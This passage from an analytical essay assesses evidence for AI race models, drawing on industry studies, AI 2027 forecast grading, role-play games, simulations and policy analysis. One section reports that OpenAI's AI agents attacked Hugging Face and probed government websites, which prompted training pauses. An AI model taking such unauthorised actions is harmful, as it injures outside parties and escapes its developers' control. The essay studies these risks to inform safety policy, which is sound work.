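A race model assumes that developers respond to one another. Cockburn and Henderson (1994) tested this in *Racing To Invest?*, using internal data on individual drug research programmes at ten large firms. In a winner-takes-all race, we might expect a firm to spend more when its rivals do, and a rival's success should leave the firm less to discover.

Cockburn and Henderson found that one firm's investment was only weakly correlated with another's once they accounted for events that affected the whole industry. They also found that a firm's research was more productive when its rivals' research went well, which they interpreted as firms learning from each other's results. The weak correlation counts against simple models in which firms match each other's spending, and the apparent learning counts against the assumption that one developer's progress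 always hurts the others.

However, they reject only the more extreme models, in which firms waste most of the prize by competing for it. They do not conclude that rivalry was absent, because models of strategic competition can produce so many patterns of investment that a weak correlation does not rule them all out.

The disk drive industry looks more like a race. In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, Lerner (1997) found that firms behind the leader improved their products more. The pattern remained after he allowed for technological opportunity, access to finance and firms leaving the industry. This counts against models in which firms that fall behind give up, at least for firms that were still in the business.

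The pattern was weaker for firms that made drives for their own use and in periods with many entrants, where an individual rival should matter less. This supports the idea that the pattern was caused by competition and not just by some general difference between leaders and laggards. But a laggard that works harder on a better drive may be just as careful as the leader, so Lerner's results test the assumption that position matters but don't test whether there is a trade-off between speed and safety.

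Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, developed a way to identify patent races in real data. They found that races are common, especially in information technology, and that winning one leads a firm to do more follow-on innovation. This lends some support to treating a first success as a lasting advantage. But in the most extreme AI race models, the winner gets something closer to control of a whole market, which is different from doing more follow-on work.

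### Speed and quality in protein research

The best evidence for the speed–safety trade-off comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, study how competition to publish first affects the quality of this work. In their model, a scientist decides how long to work on a project before publishing. More time improves the result but raises the risk that someone else publishes first. Projects with the highest scientific potential attract the most competitors, so the model predicts that scientists rush them most and do them worst.

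They tested this with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores each structure on objective measures of quality. As predicted, structures with more potential attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster and at lower quality.

The most important proteins may also be the hardest to study, which would make their structures worse even without competition. To check this, Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists whose jobs make them care less about publishing first. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the link between potential and quality would be just as strong for these scientists. It was weaker, which suggests that competition caused at least part of the problem. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures produced since 1971 would cost between 1.5 and 8.8 billion dollars.

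The study also followed a better order than the AI race experiment. Its model makes the counterintuitive prediction that the most valuable projects get the poorest work, and the data could easily have contradicted it.

In the same field, Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, tested the assumption that the winner takes everything and found that it does not hold. Winners got more attention, but teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish. Scientists therefore rushed even though coming second was worth a good deal. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, a race can reduce quality even when enmity is well below 1, as their formula implies when the teams are close together.

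A protein researcher who rushes produces a less accurate structure, which someone else can later improve, whereas haste in AI race models increases the chance of an irreversible disaster. The protein results support the assumption that competition makes people sacrifice quality for speed, but they cannot show how much an extra month of work would reduce the risk from an AI system.

### What the laboratories did in 2026

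The behaviour of AI laboratories also provides some evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Armstrong and colleagues' formula predicts this, since a leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. But it also fits most other race models, since slowing down alone also puts a developer at a disadvantage in the pacing model and in Gan's model. The condition about a lead does count against the explanation that Anthropic simply came to think the danger was smaller, because that alone would give it no reason to make its pauses depend on competitors. Even so, the change is a statement about what the company would do, and the models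 differ mainly over what companies actually do.

Race models can be tested against actions such as OpenAI's pauses in training. After its own AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) that the company had stopped training its latest models and would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards.

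Most race models leave out visible accidents, so they make no prediction about what a developer does after one. A pause after an accident may therefore be compatible with models in which everyone always races. The company may have paused to repair a fault, avoid lawsuits or satisfy regulators, and it could do all of these while still trying to win the race. In Gan's calibration, a two-week delay would lower a laboratory's chance of winning by less than one percentage point, so even a laboratory determined to win might accept it.

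Rivals' behaviour during a pause would not distinguish pacing from racing either. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader may pause until safety research or its rival catches up. A rival that kept training while OpenAI paused would therefore be consistent with both.

Public support for a slowdown is even weaker evidence. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown.

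In the two-laboratory table, Han and colleagues' dilemma zone and the middle region of the pacing model, each company can sincerely favour a common rule and still gain by speeding up until there is one. Critics explain companies' support for such a rule differently, arguing that government intervention would mainly protect the profits of established companies. A company with that motive would support a slowdown even if it thought the technology was safe.

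If the companies' support is sincere and is not about protecting profits, it is a clue to how dangerous they think AI is. A company that wants everyone to slow down probably does not believe that it is in the pacing model's low-hazard region, where companies do better by racing together. But the support does not favour one race model over another.

### Observations that could separate the models

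More revealing evidence would link each developer's safety work to its position in the race. For each major release, a researcher could record how long the developer spent on safety tests, how far ahead or behind it was, and what its rivals had recently done. The main models predict different patterns in these records.

| If this model is right | Safety testing should |
|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, with known capabilities | Take longer when the leader is further ahead |
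| Han and colleagues, with developers that copy success | Get shorter after a rival profits from skipping tests |
| Conditional strategies in the online experiment | Get shorter after a rival skips tests, whether or not it profits |
| No response to competition | Have no connection with rivals' progress or behaviour |

The time spent on tests is only a rough measure of care, since better tools might make tests shorter without making them worse. Only a few developers lead the field, and they often release systems within weeks of each other, so a researcher might need several years of releases to distinguish the predictions in the table. The auditors whom the AI Futures Project wants to place inside AI companies could collect such records much sooner than outsiders.

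### Who can stand in for a frontier developer?

Whether online participants can stand in for people who run AI companies depends on the claim being tested. If a model assumes that people in general respond to rivals in a certain way, any group of people who understand the game can provide evidence against it. But their choices may not show how often developers would cut corners. The 56% in the online experiment depends on the £2 prize, the payoffs in each round and the rule that losers face no risk, so there is no reason to expect the same figure in a real company.

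The participants also risked only their own money, whereas a failure at an AI laboratory could harm millions of people who had no say in the decision. Some people might take more care when others would suffer, and some might take less because they would not bear all the harm themselves. Fernández Domingos and Han note that their design leaves out harm to others, so it cannot show which effect is stronger.

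An AI company also decides as an organisation. Its managers have months to think, advisers who disagree with them, and staff who can object. They may understand the incentives better than someone who plays one 20-minute game, and the patent-race experiments suggest that people play closer to equilibrium with practice. But managers can't practise a race towards a catastrophe, and the game doesn't include pressure from investors. Experimenters could make the game more like a company's decision by letting teams decide together, making one player's setback cost other people money, and recruiting people who have worked on real releases.

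Past industries avoid the problem of small stakes, since drug and disk drive firms risked large amounts of their own money. However, they differ from AI in ways that affect the trade-off between speed and safety. Regulators usually require evidence that a drug is safe before a firm can sell it, so skipping safety work may not bring a drug firm any closer to the prize. When a disk drive fails, one customer loses data and the manufacturer can replace the drive. Researchers can study these industries partly because failures are common enough to count and small enough for the industry to survive, neither of which is true of the catastrophes in AI race models.

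Past industries are therefore a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size. The protein results make it more believable that close competition will make AI developers less careful, because both fields have the same pressure to be first. To estimate how much less careful developers become, researchers would need records from AI laboratories. Role-play exercises are a partial substitute. They can put people with relevant experience in charge of an imaginary laboratory, but they are much less controlled than experiments.

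## Using scenarios, role-play and simulations for what equations leave out

In most race models, a developer chooses only how fast to work and how careful to be. It can't steal a rival's research, lobby a government or start a war unless the modeller writes an equation for it. Researchers can include such actions more easily in role-play, written scenarios and computer simulations, but it is then harder to tell what caused the outcome.

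### Forty-three games about an AI race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the development of very powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. Most games had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 of the games included people working in, or training for, AI development or governance.

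Four teams play, two as governments and two as technology companies. In each turn, which represents two years, a team may take two policy actions of any kind, such as poaching a rival's staff or signing a treaty, and it divides its research effort among AI projects. Teams can keep their choices secret, and they all commit before learning what the others have chosen. A facilitator then decides what happens, often with dice, and tells the players how the world has changed. A team that reaches the most advanced AI in the game usually has to roll dice to find out whether its system is safe.

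Three facilitators, who had helped design the game, looked back over their games and agreed on twelve recurring patterns. Espionage was widespread. Companies told governments that safety mattered but often neglected it themselves. American and Chinese companies sided with their own governments, although the American side often argued over autonomous weapons. All the teams competed for researchers and chips. Crises over Taiwan were common but rarely decisive, and interruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress but did not stop it.

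The rules helped to produce several of the other patterns.

| Recurring pattern | Rule or ruling that makes it more likely |
|---|---|
| Governments react late | Companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early |
| Several teams reach the most advanced AI at once | The facilitator can announce a breakthrough that every team may use |
| Agreements to slow down break | The facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it wants to cheat |
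| China nationalises its companies more easily | An American attempt has to pass extra checks, which stand for Congress or the courts |
| American elections disrupt agreements | An election takes place every two turns, and a dice roll helps to decide it |

Gruetzemacher and colleagues state that they designed the game so that governments fall behind if they don't act early. When governments do fall behind, the result partly reflects the designers' own view. But players were free to regulate from the first turn, so it is still informative that they seldom avoided this outcome.

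The twelfth pattern depends less on any single rule. In quite a few games, a government and a company that were about to lose the race launched a cyber or military attack to stop the leader. They feared that a rival with such powerful AI would threaten their country's existence. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a follower can only overtake the leader or accept defeat.

No team delayed the release of the most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game and many players already knew about the risks. Some teams paused at an earlier stage, and those games often ended well. The format may partly explain why no team waited at the last moment, because the game was about to end and a team that waited might never have got another turn.

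How often each pattern occurred is uncertain because the facilitators filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games and otherwise relied on memory and their reports to clients. Most players were young, well-educated people from Europe and North America. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that China acted more consistently than the United States, but that result reflects how mostly Western players imagine the Chinese government.

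### A scenario that its authors could grade

A written scenario is a single detailed story about the future. The best-known one about AI is AI 2027, which appeared in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses its own AI systems to speed up AI research. During 2027, AI advances from fully automating coding to superintelligence, which means being far more capable than any human. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say in *The AI 2027 Report* that the story draws on trend extrapolation, wargames, expert feedback and experience of working at OpenAI.

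Because the story contains dates and numbers, anyone can compare it with events. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), written by the story's own authors, does this for 2025. The table shows some of its comparisons.

| Subject | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
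| A valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

For each numerical prediction, they divided the actual speed of progress by the predicted speed. Overall, they estimate that progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, but most qualitative predictions were on schedule.

The 65% figure comes from averaging within categories first, so that computing power, the subject of seven of the fifteen numerical predictions, doesn't dominate the result. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. The end of 2027 was about 32 months away when the scenario appeared. At 65% of the predicted pace, those 32 months of progress take 49 months, which moves superintelligence to mid-2029. At 84%, they take 38 months, which moves it to mid-2028. There is a good reason to average by category,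 but the choice of average shifts the date by about a year.

A mistake in a graph made another grade ambiguous. The AI Futures Project had published a graph of the coding time horizon, the length of coding task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, but the curve did not match the group's model. Actual progress was 66% as fast as the published curve but 104% as fast as a central curve from the model. The forecast was therefore either much too fast or almost exactly right, depending on which curve counts as the prediction.

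The AI Futures Project also revised its starting estimate of uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. It made the original estimate before a trial by the research organisation METR found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower, and it now thinks its figure for early 2025 was too high. Its estimate for late 2025 is about the same as its original estimate for early 2025, so a year of real improvement can look like no progress when compared with the original scenario.

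### What the grades did to the forecast

After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors calculated that the events of 2027 would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of coding was then 2029, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was the early 2030s. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added uplift and company revenue as evidence for estimating when coding would be automated. The AI Futures Project titled a later update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration caused by AI that improves AI.

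Such swings are easy to produce when a forecast depends on the shape of a curve. In the discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one contributor says that a clearly superexponential trend in time horizons, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, would point to much earlier automation. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The first three doublings take about 16 months, compared with 18 in a steady trend, a difference that would be hard to notice in noisy data. But after 60 months, the steady trend has doubled ten times, while the accelerating one has reached tasks of unlimited length.

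A reader in the forum discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* made a related point about an older forecast, Ajeya Cotra's model of when transformative AI would arrive. The model was fairly accurate about spending and the price of computing, but its assumed rate of algorithmic improvement was about 30% a year, when the real figure was closer to 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by about 4 and the second by 243, so one wrong number outweighed several good ones in a model with many parts. Another reader doubted that success on separate coding tasks shows when AI could take over software engineering as a whole, which involves much more than such tasks.

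Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, because they disagree about what the scores mean. Grading forecasts of the scores does not settle that disagreement. A scenario's forecast of benchmark scores could be perfect, and the consequences it attaches to them might still never happen.

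Some critics have made their own predictions. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptic calls the AI 2027 predictions "way off" and expects that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. The deadline makes this a useful challenge, but the two sides could still disagree about what "meaningfully" means.

### Feedback loops on a scale from 0 to 1

A simulation replaces the writer's judgement about what happens next with rules that a computer follows. In system dynamics, the modeller chooses quantities, such as AI capability and public concern, and specifies how each one raises or lowers the others. The computer then calculates how they change over time.

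In 2026, one team built a system-dynamics model of how regulation, such as a pause, might limit AI capabilities. They began with short accounts of cause and effect in plain English. In one, growing companies become so important to the economy that they can lobby successfully against a pause, which lets them grow further. Some of the team compared the accounts with published research while others turned them into diagrams and then equations. They added a quantity only if it helped complete one of the feedback loops.

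The team put everything in the model on a scale from 0 to 1 to simplify the mathematics. For AI capability, 1 means full AGI, and many of the model's assumptions fail at that point. The model represents accidents, which happen suddenly and unpredictably, as a smooth incident rate, so a single shocking accident has no separate effect. The team believes, however, that such accidents could break the lobbying loop.

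Even on this scale, the model became so complex that the team hid some of its logic in code and showed users only some of the settings. They have not yet done a sensitivity analysis. They also revised the model when its results seemed implausible, so its reasonable-looking results are not evidence that it is right. The team regards the diagram as the main product, because drawing it forced them to state assumptions they had never examined.

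One of their clearest findings comes from a much smaller model with two quantities, a growing capacity $C$ and the limits on it, $L$. A simple pair of equations that behaves as they describe is

$$\frac{dC}{dt}=a(C-L), \qquad \frac{dL}{dt}=b(C-L).$$

The gap between capacity and limits drives both. It changes at the rate $(a-b)(C-L)$, so it shrinks only if regulators turn the gap into new limits faster than developers turn it into new capacity ($b > a$). Suppose the gap is 10 and $a$ is 0.2 a year. If $b$ is 0.3, capacity rises by another 20 and levels off. If $b$ is 0.25, it rises by 40. If $b$ is 0.2, capacity never stops growing, however strict the limits were at the start. A reader can check this in a few lines, which would be impossible for the full model.

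### Language models as companies and regulators

The actors in a system-dynamics model respond to numbers by fixed rules. Language-model agents, AI systems that each play a company, agency or other actor, can also respond to a news report or a proposed deal. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses these agents to study how AI companies, a regulator, funders and the media react to tests of AI systems. The paper argues that game-theoretic models become impossible to solve as actors differ more, know different things and affect each other in more ways.

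Most such simulations produce behaviour that sounds reasonable, but that is a low standard. *GPS-Bench* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 35 studies, 15 of which relied on plausibility alone. Others can measure any errors in the paper's own simulation of AI regulation.

For each law or policy, Le and colleagues collect public records from before the decision, including votes, company filings and lobbying reports. They use these records to give each agent a history, so that an agent playing a chip company can draw on what such companies have done. The agents predict who the policy will affect, how they will act and whether it will help or harm them. Le and colleagues then compare some of the predictions with cases from 2024 onwards that people have labelled using cited evidence.

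The table shows how well untrained language models predicted whether a policy would help or harm each actor. The score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses an effect or predicts the wrong one.

| Set-up | Score |
|---|---|
| One model considers all the actors together | 0.77 |
| Separate agents, no contact | 0.65 |
| Separate agents that see one another's positions and revise once | 0.64 |
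| Separate agents, three rounds of messages | 0.70 |

The version with separate agents that negotiate most resembles real politics, but it is less accurate than a single model that reads everything at once. Le and colleagues still find separate agents useful because the agents produce proposals and coalitions that people can inspect. In their simulation of US chip export controls, for example, an agent for the chip companies persuades an agent for the US government to accept graduated limits instead of stricter ones.

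Predictions of whether a policy will be adopted are even less impressive. One model scores 0.80 using only the bill's text, while a rule based only on where the bill was proposed scores 0.86. Adding information about earlier events raises the model's score to 0.89, only slightly better than the rule.

The coalitions also depend on the agents' instructions. In one study with 13 agents, none of the 77 coalitions included both American and Chinese actors. When Le and colleagues told the agents to seek partners across that divide, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. The first result therefore doesn't show that cooperation between the two countries is hopeless, since one extra instruction was enough to produce it among the agents.

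### Four tests against a solved model

A researcher choosing between these methods and a solved model gives up some qualities to gain others.

| Method | Can another person reproduce it? | Can they isolate a cause? | Can it include things nobody wrote an equation for? | Can vividness make it seem too probable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved race model | Yes | Yes, within the model | No | Rarely, though exact numbers can mislead |
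| Role-play | Only roughly | Only by repeating games with one rule changed | Yes | Yes, especially for players |
| Written scenario | No, but others can grade it | No | Yes, if the writers think of it | Yes |
| System-dynamics simulation | Yes, with the full settings | Yes, though loops make it hard | No | Somewhat |
| Language-model agents | Partly | Rules yes, the agents' reasoning no | Sometimes | Yes |

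Role-play is the hardest method to reproduce. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising regularly compared notes but still sometimes ruled differently on whether a government could nationalise a company or how safe an AI system was. Language-model agents are easier to run again, but they are expensive and their answers vary, so Dave and colleagues also built a version in which every actor follows fixed rules. They ran this version many times to establish general patterns and used fewer language-model runs, mainly to study the actors' reasoning.

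Having two versions also helps to isolate causes. A pattern that appears under fixed rules cannot come from a quirk of the language model, though it can still come from the rules. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) describes an experiment in which changing how agents communicated and took turns changed the group's results, even though the agents' identities, preferences and payoff instructions stayed the same. Reporting only which language model played the regulator therefore leaves out part of the explanation. Tests by Pham and colleagues suggested that agents may also not understand their incentives.

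Role-play is best at bringing in actors and events that nobody planned for, but the designers still choose the teams. In Intelligence Rising, the company teams represented giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, while much of the most innovative work in those years came from smaller firms. What players find plausible can also limit a game. They often rejected the idea that one company could become rich enough to control the future, which may have been sound judgement or a failure of imagination.

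Every detail added to a scenario makes the whole scenario less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance. But a story with reasons for each step can feel more likely than a vague statement that covers many stories. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true but that working through specific hypotheses is valuable even when each one is unlikely.

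Role-play can also sway the people who run it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that facilitating the games made them much more worried about a war over AI. They had helped to write the rules, and had deliberately made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality. Because the 43 games were not observations of the world, they could show the facilitators how a war might start but gave them little reason to think one more probable.

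These errors matter more when officials use the results. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that simulations with language-model agents should not inform consequential decisions without clear limits on how people build, validate and use the simulations. It also opposes simulating groups of people who have had no part in the work. That objection is weaker for a simulated company than for a simulated public, but many AI policies affect both.

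### Taking a move from role-play into a small model

The methods are more useful together because each can fill gaps in the others. A graded scenario, for instance, can correct an input to a race model. AI 2027 put the nearest rival three months behind the leader, but its authors later estimated a gap of two months at most. This correction raises the chance of disaster from 40% to at least 60% in the earlier example of Armstrong and colleagues' model, where complete precautions take ten months and enmity is 0.5.

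Role-play can supply a missing move, and a small model can then test whether the move matters. Take the attack by a losing side and add it to Armstrong and colleagues' model. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability $h$. The follower then finishes at leisure with complete precautions, which is worth 1. If the attack fails, the leader wins with a safety of $x$, which is worth $(1-e)x$ to the follower. Either way, the conflict costs the follower $k$. Attacking is better than accepting defeat when

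$$h+(1-h)(1-e)x-k > (1-e)x, \quad\text{which gives}\quad h\,[1-(1-e)x] > k.$$

In the original model, a leader with a gap of 0.6 and an enmity of 0.5 can take complete precautions, so there is no risk. With the new move, $x$ is 1 and the condition becomes $he > k$. If an attack has a 40% chance of success, the follower attacks whenever it would lose less than 0.2 from the conflict, a fifth of what it would lose from a disaster. A wide lead therefore no longer guarantees safety, and the leader can't remove the danger by being more careful because it already takes every precaution.

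The move therefore affects this race when attacks are fairly likely to work and their cost is low, but not when their cost is high. This suggests examining factors outside the model, such as how well laboratories protect their computers and whether a cyberattack would lead to a wider war. It also gives a reason for one of the facilitators' main conclusions, that an agreement to protect each side's autonomy is critical. If such an agreement lowered enmity from 0.5 to 0.2, $he$ would fall from 0.2 to 0.08, and a follower facing a cost of 0.1 would no longer attack.

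But the calculation assumes that the follower trusts the leader to keep its promise after winning. Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubt that such trust would be easy to establish, since the winner could break its word. Another round of role-play would be a better way to examine this problem than the equation. Facilitators could run pairs of games with the same rules and similar players, but start only one game in each pair with an autonomy agreement. If the losing side attacked just as often with the agreement as without it, either the agreement had failed to lower enmity or the players were attacking for a reason that the small model leaves out.

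## Drawing policy conclusions from a race model

Even a well-tested race model supports only claims about a policy's effect in the model. A government wants to know what the policy would do in the real world, where laboratories have options that the modeller left out and a disaster can harm people outside the race. Four checks help show how much of a model's result applies there.

One step in drawing policy conclusions from a race model is to match each variable to something people can observe. "Safety" in a model might correspond to hours of tests, the share of computing power that goes to safety research, or the number of known faults left in a system. The choice matters because a law regulates the measure, which can change while the risk stays the same. If a law requires laboratories to spend 20% of their computing power on safety, a laboratory can relabel ordinary debugging as safety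 research and be no safer than before.

The analyst also has to check that the model can represent the policy. Developers in Han and colleagues' model work either safely or unsafely in each round, so the model can't represent the difference between a rule that requires a month of tests and one that requires a year. A policy may have no effect in a model because the model leaves out what the policy would change.

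Policy conclusions also depend on whose losses the model counts. Modellers often call an outcome best because it gives the players the highest total payoff, but the players are usually a few developers or governments, and a policy that is best for them can be bad for everyone else.

Finally, the analyst should look for responses to a policy that the model leaves out. In the two-laboratory example, a large enough fine for disasters makes both laboratories take care, because their only choices in the model are to take care or hurry. A real laboratory could also move its riskiest project into a subsidiary that is too poor to pay the fine.

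### Should governments ever promote risk-taking?

Han and colleagues advise governments to promote risk-taking in some long races and add that less monitoring can raise social welfare there. Their measure of social welfare counts only developers' payoffs, even in the variant where a disaster also harms rivals.

The earlier example of a long race without detection shows how much this matters. Two safe developers earn 1 each per round. Two unsafe developers earn 2 each, but lose it with probability $r$. Suppose that each disaster also costs outsiders $k$ times as much as it costs the developer. Safe work is then better for developers and outsiders together when

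$$1 > 2(1-r)-2kr, \quad\text{which gives}\quad r > \frac{1}{2(1+k)}.$$

In the paper's own calculation, safe behaviour spreads without help once the risk exceeds 25%. The table compares that figure with the new threshold.

| Outsiders' loss compared with the developer's | Safety is better for everyone together above | What policy should do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | Promote risk-taking between 25% and 50% |
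| Equal | 25% | Nothing |
| 4 times as large | 10% | Enforce safety between 10% and 25% |
| 9 times as large | 5% | Enforce safety between 5% and 25% |

The case for promoting risk disappears if outsiders lose as much as the developer does, and it becomes a case for discouraging risk if they lose more. It is weaker still if conditionally safe developers bear the full risk when they copy an unsafe rival, as they arguably should. Safety then spreads only above 50%, so some enforcement is justified if outsiders lose anything.

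If unsafe work gave outsiders better or cheaper products, the sum should include that benefit too. The advice may therefore be sound for software whose failures mainly hurt the company that sells it. It would be reckless for a system that could disable a power grid, even if the races to build the two had the same length, market and disaster risk.

### What audits can change in Gan's model

On 29 September 2026, the US president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, the accord calls for four layers of protection at each company: internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not mention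 the speed of development.

Gan concludes that the accord does not slow the race in his model. A racing laboratory's hurdle for accepting another month of delay depends only on the number of laboratories, the discount rate, the advantage of a head start and the prize's share of what is at stake. If audits affect none of these, the hurdle stays at 8.3% a month. The deduction is correct, but the conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that audits leave every laboratory free to choose its own speed.

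In one version of Gan's model, audits make every laboratory spend a larger share of its computing power on safety.

| Share spent on safety | Share spent on capability research when racing | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4.1% |

Racing becomes less dangerous, but the laboratories offset part of the improvement by going faster. Something similar happens if audits make safety research more productive instead. A 25% increase in productivity would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if laboratories kept to their old speed. But they speed up, raising their research share from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%.

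In the last row of the table, safety takes 25% of the computing power and research takes 75%, which leaves nothing for customers. The laboratories accept this because income from customers does not enter their payoffs. A real company needs that income to pay for its chips, so the model may exaggerate how much laboratories would speed up in response to audits.

It also leaves out delays that audits could cause. An auditor might find a fault that takes weeks to repair, or the board committee might refuse to approve a release. If such delays slowed every laboratory by one month, and none made up the time, Gan's figures imply that the risk would fall from 75% to about 73%. Audits could have a larger effect if they let companies verify one another's progress, because fast detection helps sustain a slow pace in Fudenberg and Koh's models. But the accord does not require companies to publish the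 results. Gan acknowledges that his model does not measure how well monitoring and oversight work.

His result therefore supports the claim that safety audits do not remove the incentive to race if each company can still gain by speeding up, which is narrower than the claim that the accord will not slow the race. This is a good reason for anyone who wants a slower race to add limits on speed, but not a good reason to abandon the audits, which can lower the risk by 21 percentage points in his table.

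### When cheaper computing power raises the risk

Governments can change the price of computing power through subsidies, taxes and export controls. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study what this does to safety. In their model, each firm buys computing power and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety. If a firm puts $X_p$ into performance and $X_s$ into safety, its performance $p$ and its odds of avoiding a disaster $s$ are

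$$p = BX_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = AX_s^{\alpha}p^{-\theta}.$$

$A$ and $B$ measure how productive the firm is. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how quickly safety and performance improve with computing power, and $\theta$ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

Suppose that computing power gets cheaper and a firm multiplies both amounts by $c$. This multiplies its odds of avoiding a disaster by $c^{\alpha-\theta\beta}$. For example, let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both be 0.5, and let the firm start with odds of 4 to 1, an 80% chance of avoiding disaster. If it doubles both amounts and $\theta$ is 0.5, the chance rises to 83%. If $\theta$ is 2, the chance falls to 74%, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes.

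Jensen and colleagues find the same dividing line when identical firms compete:

- Cheaper computing power raises the risk if $\theta > \alpha/\beta$.
- Cheaper computing power lowers the risk if $\theta < \alpha/\beta$.

They could not prove this, so they checked it by computer for many sets of numbers. Their introduction also states the condition backwards, so an official who read only that section would come away with the opposite advice.

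Unlike the price of computing power, $\theta$ is not easy to observe. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that scores on some safety benchmarks improve with computing power, which gives a rough idea of $\alpha$. To estimate $\theta$, researchers would have to compare how much work it takes to make successive systems equally safe, and they would first need to agree on what "equally safe" means for systems with different abilities. Without an estimate of $\theta$, a government cannot use the model to decide whether to tax or subsidise computing power.

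The dividing line also rests on the assumption that every firm pays the same price. An export control raises the price for only some firms, and a discount from a cloud provider lowers it for one. In the model, a large enough subsidy to a single firm makes the race almost perfectly safe, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can focus on safety. A small subsidy can make the race more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues point out that the benefit of a large subsidy depends on the prize having a fixed size. If better performance is valuable in itself, a firm without serious rivals still has a reason to neglect safety.

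Even helping the more careful firm can backfire. If a firm is careful because it thinks safety is hard to achieve, subsidising it reliably makes the race safer only when its rival is far more complacent and the winner alone can cause a disaster. If it is careful because it thinks a disaster would be very harmful, subsidising the other firm is often safer, because the careful firm gives up less safety to keep up with a stronger rival than the other firm would.

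In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources can make a race safer when there are few firms but not when there are many. The model holds the number of firms fixed, which is an important omission because cheap computing power might attract new ones. A subsidy that drew in competitors could therefore undo its own benefit. Dziuda, one of the economists, says in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that the answer may be to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

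### Is an AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

People often describe competition in AI as a prisoner's dilemma. In the standard story, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor puts two suspects in separate cells and offers each a reward for confessing. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither confessed than if both did. The two-laboratory example is a prisoner's dilemma when the disaster risk is 20% but not when it is 50%, because at 50% a laboratory with a careful rival prefers to take care too.

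The game used to model a race implies a policy recommendation. If the race is a one-off prisoner's dilemma, promises have no effect and only an enforceable rule can stop it. Other games imply other policies, and changing one assumed payoff can be enough to change the game.

Roussel and colleagues, for example, model two countries that can race towards superintelligence or pause. A safe victory is worth 1, and the loss from a catastrophe is measured on the same scale. The table shows the payoffs from their formulas for two equally capable countries when the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology. Each payoff is for the country whose choice comes first in the heading.

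| Cost of catastrophe | Pause, rival pauses | Race, rival pauses | Pause, rival races | Race, rival races | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Race, whatever the rival does |
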